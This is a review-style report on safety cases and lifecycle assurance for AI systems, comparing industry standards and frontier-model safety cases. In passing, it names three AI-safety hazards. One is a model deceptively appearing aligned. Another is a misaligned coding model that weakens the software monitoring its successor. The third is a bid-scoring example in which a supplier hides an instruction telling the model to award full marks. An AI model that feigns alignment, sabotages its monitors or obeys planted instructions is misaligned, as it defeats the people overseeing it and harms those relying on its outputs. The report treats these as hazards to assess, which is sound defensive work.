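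The environment was also unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use only within DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products with billions of users. The reviewers considered severity, exposure and controllability, the same three factors that carmakers rate under ISO 26262. Severity was high because of the topic DeepMind had chosen, exposure depended on what "internal" meant, and controllability was uncertain. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour.

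DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. With such a definition, a developer could set a target probability. If society tolerated one such incident in 10,000 years of use (an invented figure), a case valid for four months could allow a probability of at most 1 in 30,000. The developer would have to divide this among all the ways the harm could happen. Nobody could measure such a small probability directly, but the target would still determine how strict the development process had to be, as it does for conventional software under IEC 61508.

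The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their criticism depends on that standard, since a research paper about a form of argument does not need a hazard log. They also praised the case's clear structure and found it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Still, the published case alone would not give a regulator enough information to approve a deployment.

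For operation, Barrett and colleagues asked for three additions:

- Events that trigger a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment.
- A process for feeding near misses and unusual behaviour back into the hazard log.
- Measurable limits beyond which the case no longer holds, stated in terms of model version, deployment and capability.

DeepMind had extended the safety case to cover "immediate successors" within a four-month window, without measurable criteria. During those months, a developer works to improve a model's planning and situational awareness to make it more useful. The safety argument depends on the model lacking some of these abilities, so the developer's normal work can invalidate the argument before it expires.

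The four-month period is also short for outside scrutiny. A three-month review that started on the day of publication would leave one month to use its findings. The actual review appeared about eleven months after the safety case. Reviewers would probably have to start during development to finish in time, which Barrett and colleagues leave for future work.

### Deployment decisions and the through-life view

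Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the way frontier safety cases separate development from deployment. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record is relevant only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind it. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until decommissioning. Most frontier safety cases instead justify releasing a model that already exists, so Feakins and colleagues think the record in other industries gives them much less support.

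An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm at each step of the design, and a bird-strike test is only one part of the evidence. Similarly, a frontier developer worried that a model could help people make biological weapons could first change the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add safeguards around it. Someone would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. If the developer starts the safety case after training, it can't influence the data.

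Feakins and colleagues also sketch a safety argument that covers development, deployment and the time after deployment. They apply it to two hazardous events: a model deceptively appearing aligned, and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their evidence comes from published research instead of a single system, so the sketch shows how to organise such an argument but does not demonstrate that any model is safe.

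Limiting a safety case to one decision gives reviewers a definite question, such as whether these users may have this model with these safeguards. Clymer and colleagues, whose work influenced the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, focused on deployment decisions and tied each case to a "deployment window". They thought developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that a case could be valid for two years, for example, and should state which later changes would require an update. An expiry date prevents a developer from using an old case to justify a very different model.

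DeepMind's four months also reflect its testing schedule. The company sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled tests will not reach the dangerous level. This assumption is reasonable only if the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is larger than the progress between tests.

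These reasons justify limiting how long a conclusion remains valid, but not leaving earlier decisions out of the evidence. A developer could maintain one safety case from the start of a project and issue a separate, dated approval for each deployment. The early hazard analysis would have to be provisional, because training may produce unexpected capabilities.

The through-life view is especially important when developers use one model to build the next. Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model that writes code inside the company could weaken the software that monitors its successor. They consider this scenario to have low to moderate plausibility but to be increasingly likely. The harm might occur months or years later, when the first model's safety case has expired and the second model's case is based on the assumption that the monitoring software works.

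*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. It also cautions that they may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out unknown risks. Safety cases for trains have the same limit, but railway engineers can draw on a much longer record of accidents to identify hazards. The objection is a good reason to treat approval of a frontier model as provisional, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases, since a developer without one would face the same unknown risks and open less of its reasoning to criticism.

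### An operational design domain for a general-purpose model

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes giving general-purpose AI an operational design domain (ODD), like those used for self-driving cars. The ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" through which a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or language, and assets. Assessors go through the combinations, record the hazards, and rate each by severity and frequency. They then add safeguards and rate the hazards again. Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

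*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a government pilot that can serve as an example. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who used to score each supplier's bid for a public contract. The model takes the bid and the scoring rules as input. The entries below are invented.

| ODD category | Entry for the bid-scoring system |
|---|---|
| Application | Scoring bids for government contracts |
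| People involved | One human reviewer; suppliers, whose bids the model scores |
| Vector | The text of the bid, which becomes part of the model's input |
| Protected characteristics | Language, in case the model favours fluent writing |
| Assets | Public money and confidential bids |

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in its bid for the model to award full marks. Khlaaf rates severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A moderate financial loss has a severity of 3. If the trick works in more than one bid in 1,000 but fewer than one in ten, its frequency is C, so the hazard is rated 3C. The office could remove hidden text and ask a second person to check any bid on which the scores differ widely. If the trick then worked in fewer than one bid in 1,000, the rating might fall to 3D. Khlaaf does not set a general threshold for acceptable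 risk and leaves open how to estimate the frequencies.

The ODD makes a hazard analysis possible, but it needs at least one more entry, the model version. Otherwise, the supplier could replace GPT-4o without changing any listed condition. The boundary is also harder to define than in aviation, where engineers can state ranges of altitude and speed. Text has no such ranges, so the office has to rely on restrictions it can enforce, such as who may submit documents and which tools the model may use.

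The result is a safety case for a single-use system that happens to contain a general-purpose model. Khlaaf intends this and argues by analogy with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. This is the right outcome for the government office, which needs to know whether its own procedure is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes the same approach in an example about a company, RobotCorp. The company assures its own configuration of a Gemini 2.5 coding agent and treats the supplied agent as part of the environment.

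But RobotCorp's case still relies on the supplied agent, and the supplier's problem remains unsolved. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application. Within a single area, 16 roles for people, 6 main vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets give over 12,000 combinations. Assessors of one known system could quickly dismiss most of these, but a company that sells access to millions of customers cannot describe every system those customers will build. *Safety cases for frontier AI* mentions the option of limiting sales to assessed applications, but a general-purpose model would then lose much of its value.

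An operational design domain (ODD) would be more practical for the internal deployment in DeepMind's safety case than for a general release, because the company controls which employees use the model, for which tasks and with which tools. A general release needs two linked safety cases. In the first, the supplier would have to justify claims about the model that hold across many uses. In the second, each buyer would have to show that its system stays within the limits of those claims.

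### Reusable arguments for AI safety cases

Buyers could prepare such safety cases more quickly if they did not have to invent each argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviewed 112 studies, collected in August 2025, to identify structures that buyers could reuse. Most of the cases make a claim that holds only under stated conditions and support it with test results, but they otherwise vary widely. Many claim that a system is no worse than some comparator without establishing how safe the comparator is or setting a numerical limit. Many also do not specify how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence must be. At most 10 percent of the studies link safety claims to monitoring and management decisions during operation.

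In response, the review proposes four patterns. Each one combines a type of claim with suitable arguments and evidence, and developers can use several in one safety case.

| Pattern | Problem it addresses | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | New hazards appear during testing | The system is safe for these tasks under these controls |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the correct answers | The system is at least as safe as what it replaces |
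| Continuous evolution | The system keeps changing | The system is still safe after this update |
| Threshold comparator | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the limits for this use |

The case study, a bid-scoring pilot, uses only the marginal-risk pattern. On 200 synthetic tenders, the model and a person gave inconsistent scores 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. The limit was 5 percent. The pattern makes the comparator and the limit explicit, so their weaknesses are easy to see. A rate of 4.9 percent would have met the limit, even though the model and a person would have been clearly less consistent than two people. Consistency is also only a substitute for correctness, because two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

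The continuous-evolution pattern addresses much of what Barrett and colleagues asked for in the operation phase. It has developers show that they controlled the change, that the new version is not significantly worse, and that safety indicators stay within preset limits. However, it lets them compare each version only with the previous one. The FDA's change plans for medical devices also require a comparison with the original.

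Patterns like these can keep a team from forgetting a standard part of the argument, but they don't supply facts about a particular deployment. A team could fill in every field of a template without understanding its system. The patterns also need more trials, especially on systems that can take actions as well as give scores.

### Phases covered

The second column shows grades for DeepMind's safety case as published. The third column combines the proposals by other authors, which nobody has yet applied together to one system.

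| Phase | DeepMind's case | Other proposals combined |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Named: three threats in prose | Guided: ODD categories and risk ratings from Khlaaf |
| Requirements and architecture | Not covered | Named: safeguards become safety requirements |
| Data | Not covered | Named: a source of hazards |
| Model design and training | Not covered | Named: controls during development, from Feakins and colleagues |
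| Verification and validation | Demonstrated for the language model alone | Demonstrated for bid scoring, on synthetic tenders |
| Integration and release | Named: internal deployment, without details | Named: approval of each release |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Named: a four-month validity period | Guided: the continuous-evolution pattern |
| Retirement | Not covered | Named: a safety case maintained until decommissioning |

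## Where coverage is missing, and what a full method needs

No method described so far covers all eight lifecycle phases in depth. In the table, D means demonstrated, G means guided, N means named, and a dash means not covered. Each cell shows the best grade that any part of the phase has reached, so a D can reflect one narrow trial. The last row pools separate proposals that nobody has applied together.

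| Method | Hazards | Requirements | Data | Training | Verification | Release | Operation | Retirement | Domain | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | D | D | G | N | D | G | G | N | Road vehicles | Many; data guidance omits reinforcement learning |
| UL 4600 | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | Autonomous vehicles and machines | Any, without techniques |
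| EASA guidance and draft ARP6983/ED-324 | D | G | G | G | G | G | N | – | Aviation | Supervised and frozen |
| Siemens rail process with safe.trAIn | D | D | G | G | D | G | D | – | Rail | Learned perception |
| ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and FDA change plans | G | G | G | D | D | G | D | N | Medical devices | Mostly locked models |
| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | N | D | D | D | D | D | D | – | General; tried on simulated vehicles | Supervised; reinforcement |
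| SACE | G | G | – | – | G | N | G | – | General | Any autonomous system |
| Safety ArtISt | D | D | D | D | D | D | N | – | General; tried with rail data | Many; tried on decision trees |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | N | G | G | N | G | N | N | N | General | Any, sorted into classes |
| Proposals for general-purpose models | G | N | N | N | D | N | G | N | General; tried on public contracts | General-purpose models |

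The table leaves out VDE-AR-E 2842-61, AI-FSM and the EU AI Act because they mainly list phases. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle to a learned object detector, but its purpose is to illustrate how the phases fit together, so this report does not count it as a demonstration.

### The thinnest phases

Retirement is by far the least covered phase. Five rows name it, five omit it, and none offers a technique with a pass mark. Model training is next, but by a small margin. Five rows give at least some guidance on it, compared with six each for release and operation, seven each for hazard analysis and data, eight for requirements, and nine for verification. Operation is not unusually weak on these counts, although it ties with training if the pooled last row is left out.

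A low count matters less for training than for operation. A badly trained model should fail verification before anyone depends on it, but no later phase will catch a problem missed in operation. A fair number of methods address operation, but in little depth, and the three demonstrations in that column are small. The rail project tested a detector for unknown objects, the SMIRK team ran an anomaly detector in a simulator, and the makers of Fibresolve updated their software under an approved plan. None of them started from an alarm in service and went on to redo the hazard analysis, retrain the model and revise the safety case.

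Research on data has the same weakness. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found methods for many points in the lifecycle, from recording the origin of data to retraining a model after drift. None of the included studies covered the whole lifecycle or connected evidence from data collection with controls during training and responses once the system is in use.

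The SMIRK team, which combined ISO 21448 with AMLAS, probably came closest to a complete run. It took one system through seven phases, but only in a simulator. Of the 24 cells marked D, only the three for medical devices come from an authorised product.

### Industries with little published use

If the methods are pooled by industry, road vehicles and rail each reach D in seven phases, although the evidence in each comes from unrelated functions. Medical devices reach D in three phases and aviation in one, yet aviation has more guidance on training than the road standards do. The number of demonstrations depends partly on how freely developers can experiment and publish, so a low number does not mean that an industry is careless.

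Shipping has new guidance, but the table includes no demonstration from that industry. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. The code is goal-based and aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) reports. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* gives July 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version.

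Developers still have to turn such a goal into numbers. If a human lookout missed one small boat in 50 (an invented figure), a machine-learning lookout would need about 150 independent encounters without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse. Few ships could supply that evidence yet. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that fully crewless or remotely operated commercial ships are still rare, although trials are expanding. Outsiders also had trouble judging the code at first because the final text was not public. In June, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) had to rely on an advanced draft.

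In nuclear power, the rules may explain the lack of demonstrations. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear power stations, bans AI at high integrity levels. It also says that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, partly because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test. The only safety standard it identifies as allowing AI is ISO 26262, which does so only because it does not mention AI. That omission may have helped carmakers to experiment, though the size of their industry is probably a bigger reason for their lead.

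The space industry has the SAFEXPLAIN demonstrator and case study, both without published measurements. Machinery has a few small trials and the hypothetical warehouse robot in TR 5469. EU law requires an independent body to assess certain AI-based safety components for machines, so more worked cases may follow, but manufacturers do not have to publish them. Coverage in defence is the hardest to judge, because developers of weapons and military vehicles have strong reasons to keep their safety cases secret. Defence has still influenced civilian methods. For example, Khlaaf recommends basing AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard.

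### From hazards to evidence about components

Each gap in the table points to a property that a full method would need. These properties are easy to claim, so each one also needs a test.

A full method has to link every hazard to evidence about the components that could cause it. Existing methods lose this link in different places. AMLAS takes the hazards as given, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided up the vehicle's tolerable risk, and the SMIRK team took its 7 percent limit from earlier research. The missing calculation can be short. Suppose a braking system meets E emergencies per kilometre, a missed emergency leads to a collision with probability c, and society tolerates R collisions per kilometre from missed emergencies. The system may then miss a share of emergencies of at most

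p = R/(E × c).

With two emergencies per million kilometres, c = 0.5 and one tolerated collision per 100 million kilometres (all invented), p is 1 percent.

To test the link, an assessor can make R ten times stricter and see what changes. The permitted miss rate should fall to 0.1 percent, and the required number of test encounters without a miss should rise from about 300 to about 3,000. If the requirements and the test plan stay the same, the developers did not derive them from the hazard.

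The calculation also has to start from harm rather than from what the system is meant to do. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that crossing a lane line must not force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still violate this requirement.

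Next, a full method needs dataset requirements. Only AMLAS and Safety ArtISt have been demonstrated in the data phase, and only with simulated or synthetic data. There are many demonstrations on cars in other phases, but the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) finds that automotive standards give data far less explicit weight than general AI safety standards do. The National Academies recommend specifying a learned component by how much data each scenario needs and how that data must vary. Developers can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against dataset size. For example, if quadrupling the data halves the error rate, cutting the error rate from 4 to 1 percent takes 16 times as much data.

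The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. A good test of a method would be to give two teams the same hazard analysis and have them write dataset requirements separately. If one team asked for 500 images of wheelchair users at night and the other did not mention them, the method would be leaving too much to individual judgement.

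Techniques must also suit the kind of AI. Most of the demonstrations come from supervised learning, even though the last column of the table looks broad. AMLAS-RL is the best example of a proper test, because the York team applied an existing method to a new kind of learning and reported which instructions had to change. A second test would give engineers a system outside the method's scope, such as a brake controller that keeps learning on the road. A sound method should lead them to reject the system or look for other techniques.

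### Change, monitoring and retirement

A method also needs rules for deciding which safety evidence is still valid after a change. Cârlan and colleagues report that companies still maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error, and that existing approaches give guidance for only a few kinds of change. Researchers could test a set of rules on changes whose effects they already know, such as a new camera, a retrained model or a new group of users, and check whether engineers using the rules choose the right evidence to renew.

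The trial should report the share of affected evidence that engineers overlooked and the amount of unaffected evidence that they renewed anyway. For example, if a change affects 10 of 40 pieces of evidence, engineers who renew all 40 overlook none but waste the work on 30. To show with 95 percent confidence that engineers overlook less than 5 percent of affected evidence, the trial would need about 60 affected pieces with none overlooked, so it would have to include several changes.

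Monitoring should be tied to specific claims in the safety case, because developers cannot check some assumptions before release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a promising approach in medical imaging, where automated monitoring leads to review by medical experts and follow-up investigations. The National Academies give novelty detectors, which should raise an alarm when an unfamiliar object appears, as an example of an assumption that cannot be checked in advance. Developers test these detectors with unfamiliar objects they choose themselves, and have to assume that these resemble the ones the system will encounter later. They should treat any safety claim that relies on such a detector as provisional until there is evidence from use.

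People's behaviour needs monitoring too. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs weakens their safeguards. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and systems for reporting problems. With an automatic brake, one warning sign might be that drivers look away from the road for longer each month, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

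An assessor could test the connection by secretly breaking an assumption during a trial, for instance by replacing a camera with one that has a different lens. The important measure is how long someone takes to restrict the system or withdraw the claim that depended on the old camera, because a fast alarm is of little use if nobody acts on it promptly.

A full method would have to develop its guidance on retirement almost from scratch. The hard case is withdrawing one model from machines that stay in use. For example, drivers who have relied on automatic braking for five years may follow the car in front more closely than they used to, so the developer needs a hazard analysis of the car without automatic braking. Someone also has to keep the model and its records for later accident investigations. When a supplier retires a general-purpose model, its customers need time to reassess their own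 systems with the replacement.

A rehearsal on part of a fleet would test such guidance. If 98 percent of a million cars install the final update, 20,000 still run the old model. The pass criteria could include a maximum number of cars still running the old model after 90 days and a plan for those cars. The rehearsal should also measure whether drivers notice that the function is gone.

### Tools and cost

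Errors in development tools can undermine evidence from every phase. A faulty simulator may produce misleading test results, and a faulty converter may change a model after it has passed its tests. EASA's guidance and Safety ArtISt address tool errors directly, but most other methods barely cover them.

The problem grows when AI helps with the engineering. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reviews the available checks and finds a limit to each. A proof is only as good as the formal description of the problem, and a statistical check depends on its sampling assumptions and on the tool staying the same. An engineer's signature gives a result authority, and keeping the same version of a tool makes its results repeatable, but neither makes the result correct.

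A direct test is to plant faults in the tools and count how many the method's checks reveal. The faults could include swapped labels, a simulator that makes wet roads too grippy, and a converter that rounds numbers too coarsely. Safety ArtISt would probably do well on the converter fault, because its paper reports catching such rounding errors in a braking controller.

Cost is the least documented property of these methods. Silva Neto and colleagues called their own method cost-effective without reporting hours, and SMIRK's two-year project covered only one simple function. A useful trial would record the hours an outside team spent on each phase, for both the first release and the first update. If the release took 10,000 hours and the update 8,000, frequent retraining would be impractical for most companies. The trial should also record how many planted faults the team found, because a team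 could save hours by skipping checks.

### The fifteen research themes of 2022

The ninth property is a stable core with industry-specific parts. Silva Neto and colleagues compiled a different list. They drew the first eleven themes below from the future work discussed in 271 of the 329 papers they reviewed, and added the last four themselves.

| Research theme | Closest property |
|---|---|
| Systematic methods for the whole lifecycle | All nine together |
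| Justified choice of AI type and settings | Techniques matched to kinds of AI |
| Effect of datasets on safety | Dataset requirements |
| Lists of AI failure modes | Hazards traced to evidence |
| Requirements and traceability | Hazards traced to evidence |
| Redundant AI components | Techniques matched to kinds of AI |
| Fit between a model and its environment | Monitoring tied to the safety case |
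| Moral and ethical aspects | None |
| Safety and security together | None |
| Explainable AI | Techniques matched to kinds of AI |
| Quantum computing | None |
| Development tools and software libraries | Tool assurance |
| AI on programmable chips | Techniques matched to kinds of AI |
| Reuse of conventional safety practice | Stable core |
| Cost of the process | Known cost |

The themes do not include retirement, although Silva Neto and colleagues write that assurance should continue until decommissioning. They discuss change mainly for online learning, where they ask how often developers should review the safety argument. Both omissions are understandable in a list built from research papers, since few researchers operate a product for years or withdraw one.

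The nine properties omit security, which is a real gap. The gap does not show up in a table of phases because an attacker can interfere in any phase, for example by poisoning training data or putting a sticker on a road sign. Security fits best in the hazard analysis, with deliberate attack as one possible cause of a hazard. Ethical dilemmas, such as whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone, belong with the decision about which harms society tolerates. Quantum computers might speed up the verification of neural networks, but Silva Neto and colleagues see that as a long-term prospect.

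Failure modes are more controversial. Silva Neto and colleagues want lists of failure modes for each kind of AI, modelled on the lists that rail engineers use for hardware, with entries such as a lost connection between two neurons. Khlaaf objects to borrowing hardware techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, because they assume parts that fail at random. The objection is convincing for learned behaviour. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, even though no part of it was broken. But AI runs on chips that do fail at random, so the lists would still be useful for the hardware.

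### The dispute over a single method

Supporters of a general method want to make safety engineers easier to train. Silva Neto and colleagues do not expect today's safety engineers to know much about AI, and they think training people in both fields will be slow. A common process with recommended techniques would save engineers from searching hundreds of papers for each project.

In *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021) outline an eight-step process for software in industries from aerospace to health care. They consider more than half of the steps generic, including hazard analysis, the safety concept and the safety case. Companies could reuse the same techniques and tools for these steps in every industry, which would reduce the cost of assessment.

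This count overstates how much would carry over to AI. The steps that Zeller and colleagues leave to each industry include verification and validation, where learned components cause much of the difficulty. Their process was also written for conventional software, so it has no steps for data or training. They had not yet tried it in different industries, and listed that as future work.

System-safety researchers such as Dobbe, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that a reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because hazards arise from the way people, organisations and technology interact. For example, even if developers removed every measurable bias from a model that predicts crime, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily would still make more arrests there, and those arrests would become training data for the next model. Developers could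 complete a general checklist for models without noticing this feedback loop.

The fatal crash involving a white truck against a bright sky also had a cause outside the perception system. US investigators found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Training the system on more images of white trucks might have prevented that crash, but it would not have corrected the driver's reliance on the system.

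In *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, Coldicutt similarly concludes from more than 300 sources that assurance focused on technology misses wider effects, and that buyers often cannot learn enough about a system's training data and suppliers to assess the risk. Coldicutt includes harm to workers and the environment, which goes well beyond functional safety, but the point about suppliers applies to anyone who builds a product around another company's model.

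These arguments are stronger against methods that examine only the model than against general methods. Dobbe recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis technique, which engineers can use in any industry. It gives them general questions, such as what happens if a control action comes too late, and they answer them for their own system. The York researchers accept much of the criticism. Hawkins and colleagues write that safety considerations have meaning only within the wider system and its operating context. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of a method's content, as opposed to its questions, can be the same everywhere.

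### A general core with industry profiles

One compromise is a general core that defines the order of work, the calculations and the links between documents, with a profile for each industry that defines limits and vocabulary. IEC 61508, from which many industry standards are derived, is the obvious precedent.

Integrity levels, for example, cannot go in the core, because the same letter stands for different failure rates in different industries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) puts level D at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for cars, where it is the strictest level, and about 10⁻³ for airborne software, where it is the second most lenient. By the rule T ≈ 3/λ, where T is the test time and λ the failure rate, showing these rates by testing alone would take 300 million hours for cars and 3,000 for airborne software. The core should therefore give the formula and leave the value of λ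 to the profile.

Profiles would also have to specify what evidence an industry accepts. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) summarises comparisons of safety standards in six industries, which found significant differences in areas such as planning, test coverage and the independence of verification. Mathematical proof is effective in production software for rail and aviation, and to some extent nuclear power, so assessors in those industries might be more willing than others to accept a proof about a neural network.

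The next table sketches how the division might work.

| Topic | General core | Profile for road vehicles | Profile for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | Derive limits for each component from it | Collisions, compared with human drivers | Injuries, weighed against benefit to patients |
| Response to an alarm | Define a safe response and test it | Slow down, stop or alert the driver | Send the case to a doctor |
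| Change | Identify the evidence that each change affects | Approve the modified system again | Skip a new review if the change follows an approved plan |
| Retirement | Confirm the withdrawal and analyse what remains | Cars that stay on the road without the function | Hospitals that need a replacement first |

An assessor could test whether the core is empty by applying it to several flawed projects and seeing whether it exposes any of them. The rejection of the São Paulo braking controller suggests that the core has content but must be combined with a numerical limit from outside. The controller's high recall might have looked good enough if the team had not calculated a failure rate, and the team needed the SIL 4 limit to judge whether that rate was acceptable.

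The core's stability needs a separate test, in which teams in two industries apply it and record every instruction they had to change. If they rewrite most of it, the core provides little more than a list of topics. SAFEXPLAIN's core demo came closest to this test, but it has no published record of the changes.

The compromise seems better than either extreme, though most of the work would go into the profiles. Each industry would have to write its own, agree on its limits and revise it whenever the core changed. Shipping, with a voluntary code and few crewless vessels, has little experience for setting those limits. Carmakers have far more experience but still lack an agreed way to turn a vehicle's tolerable risk into an error rate for its pedestrian detector.
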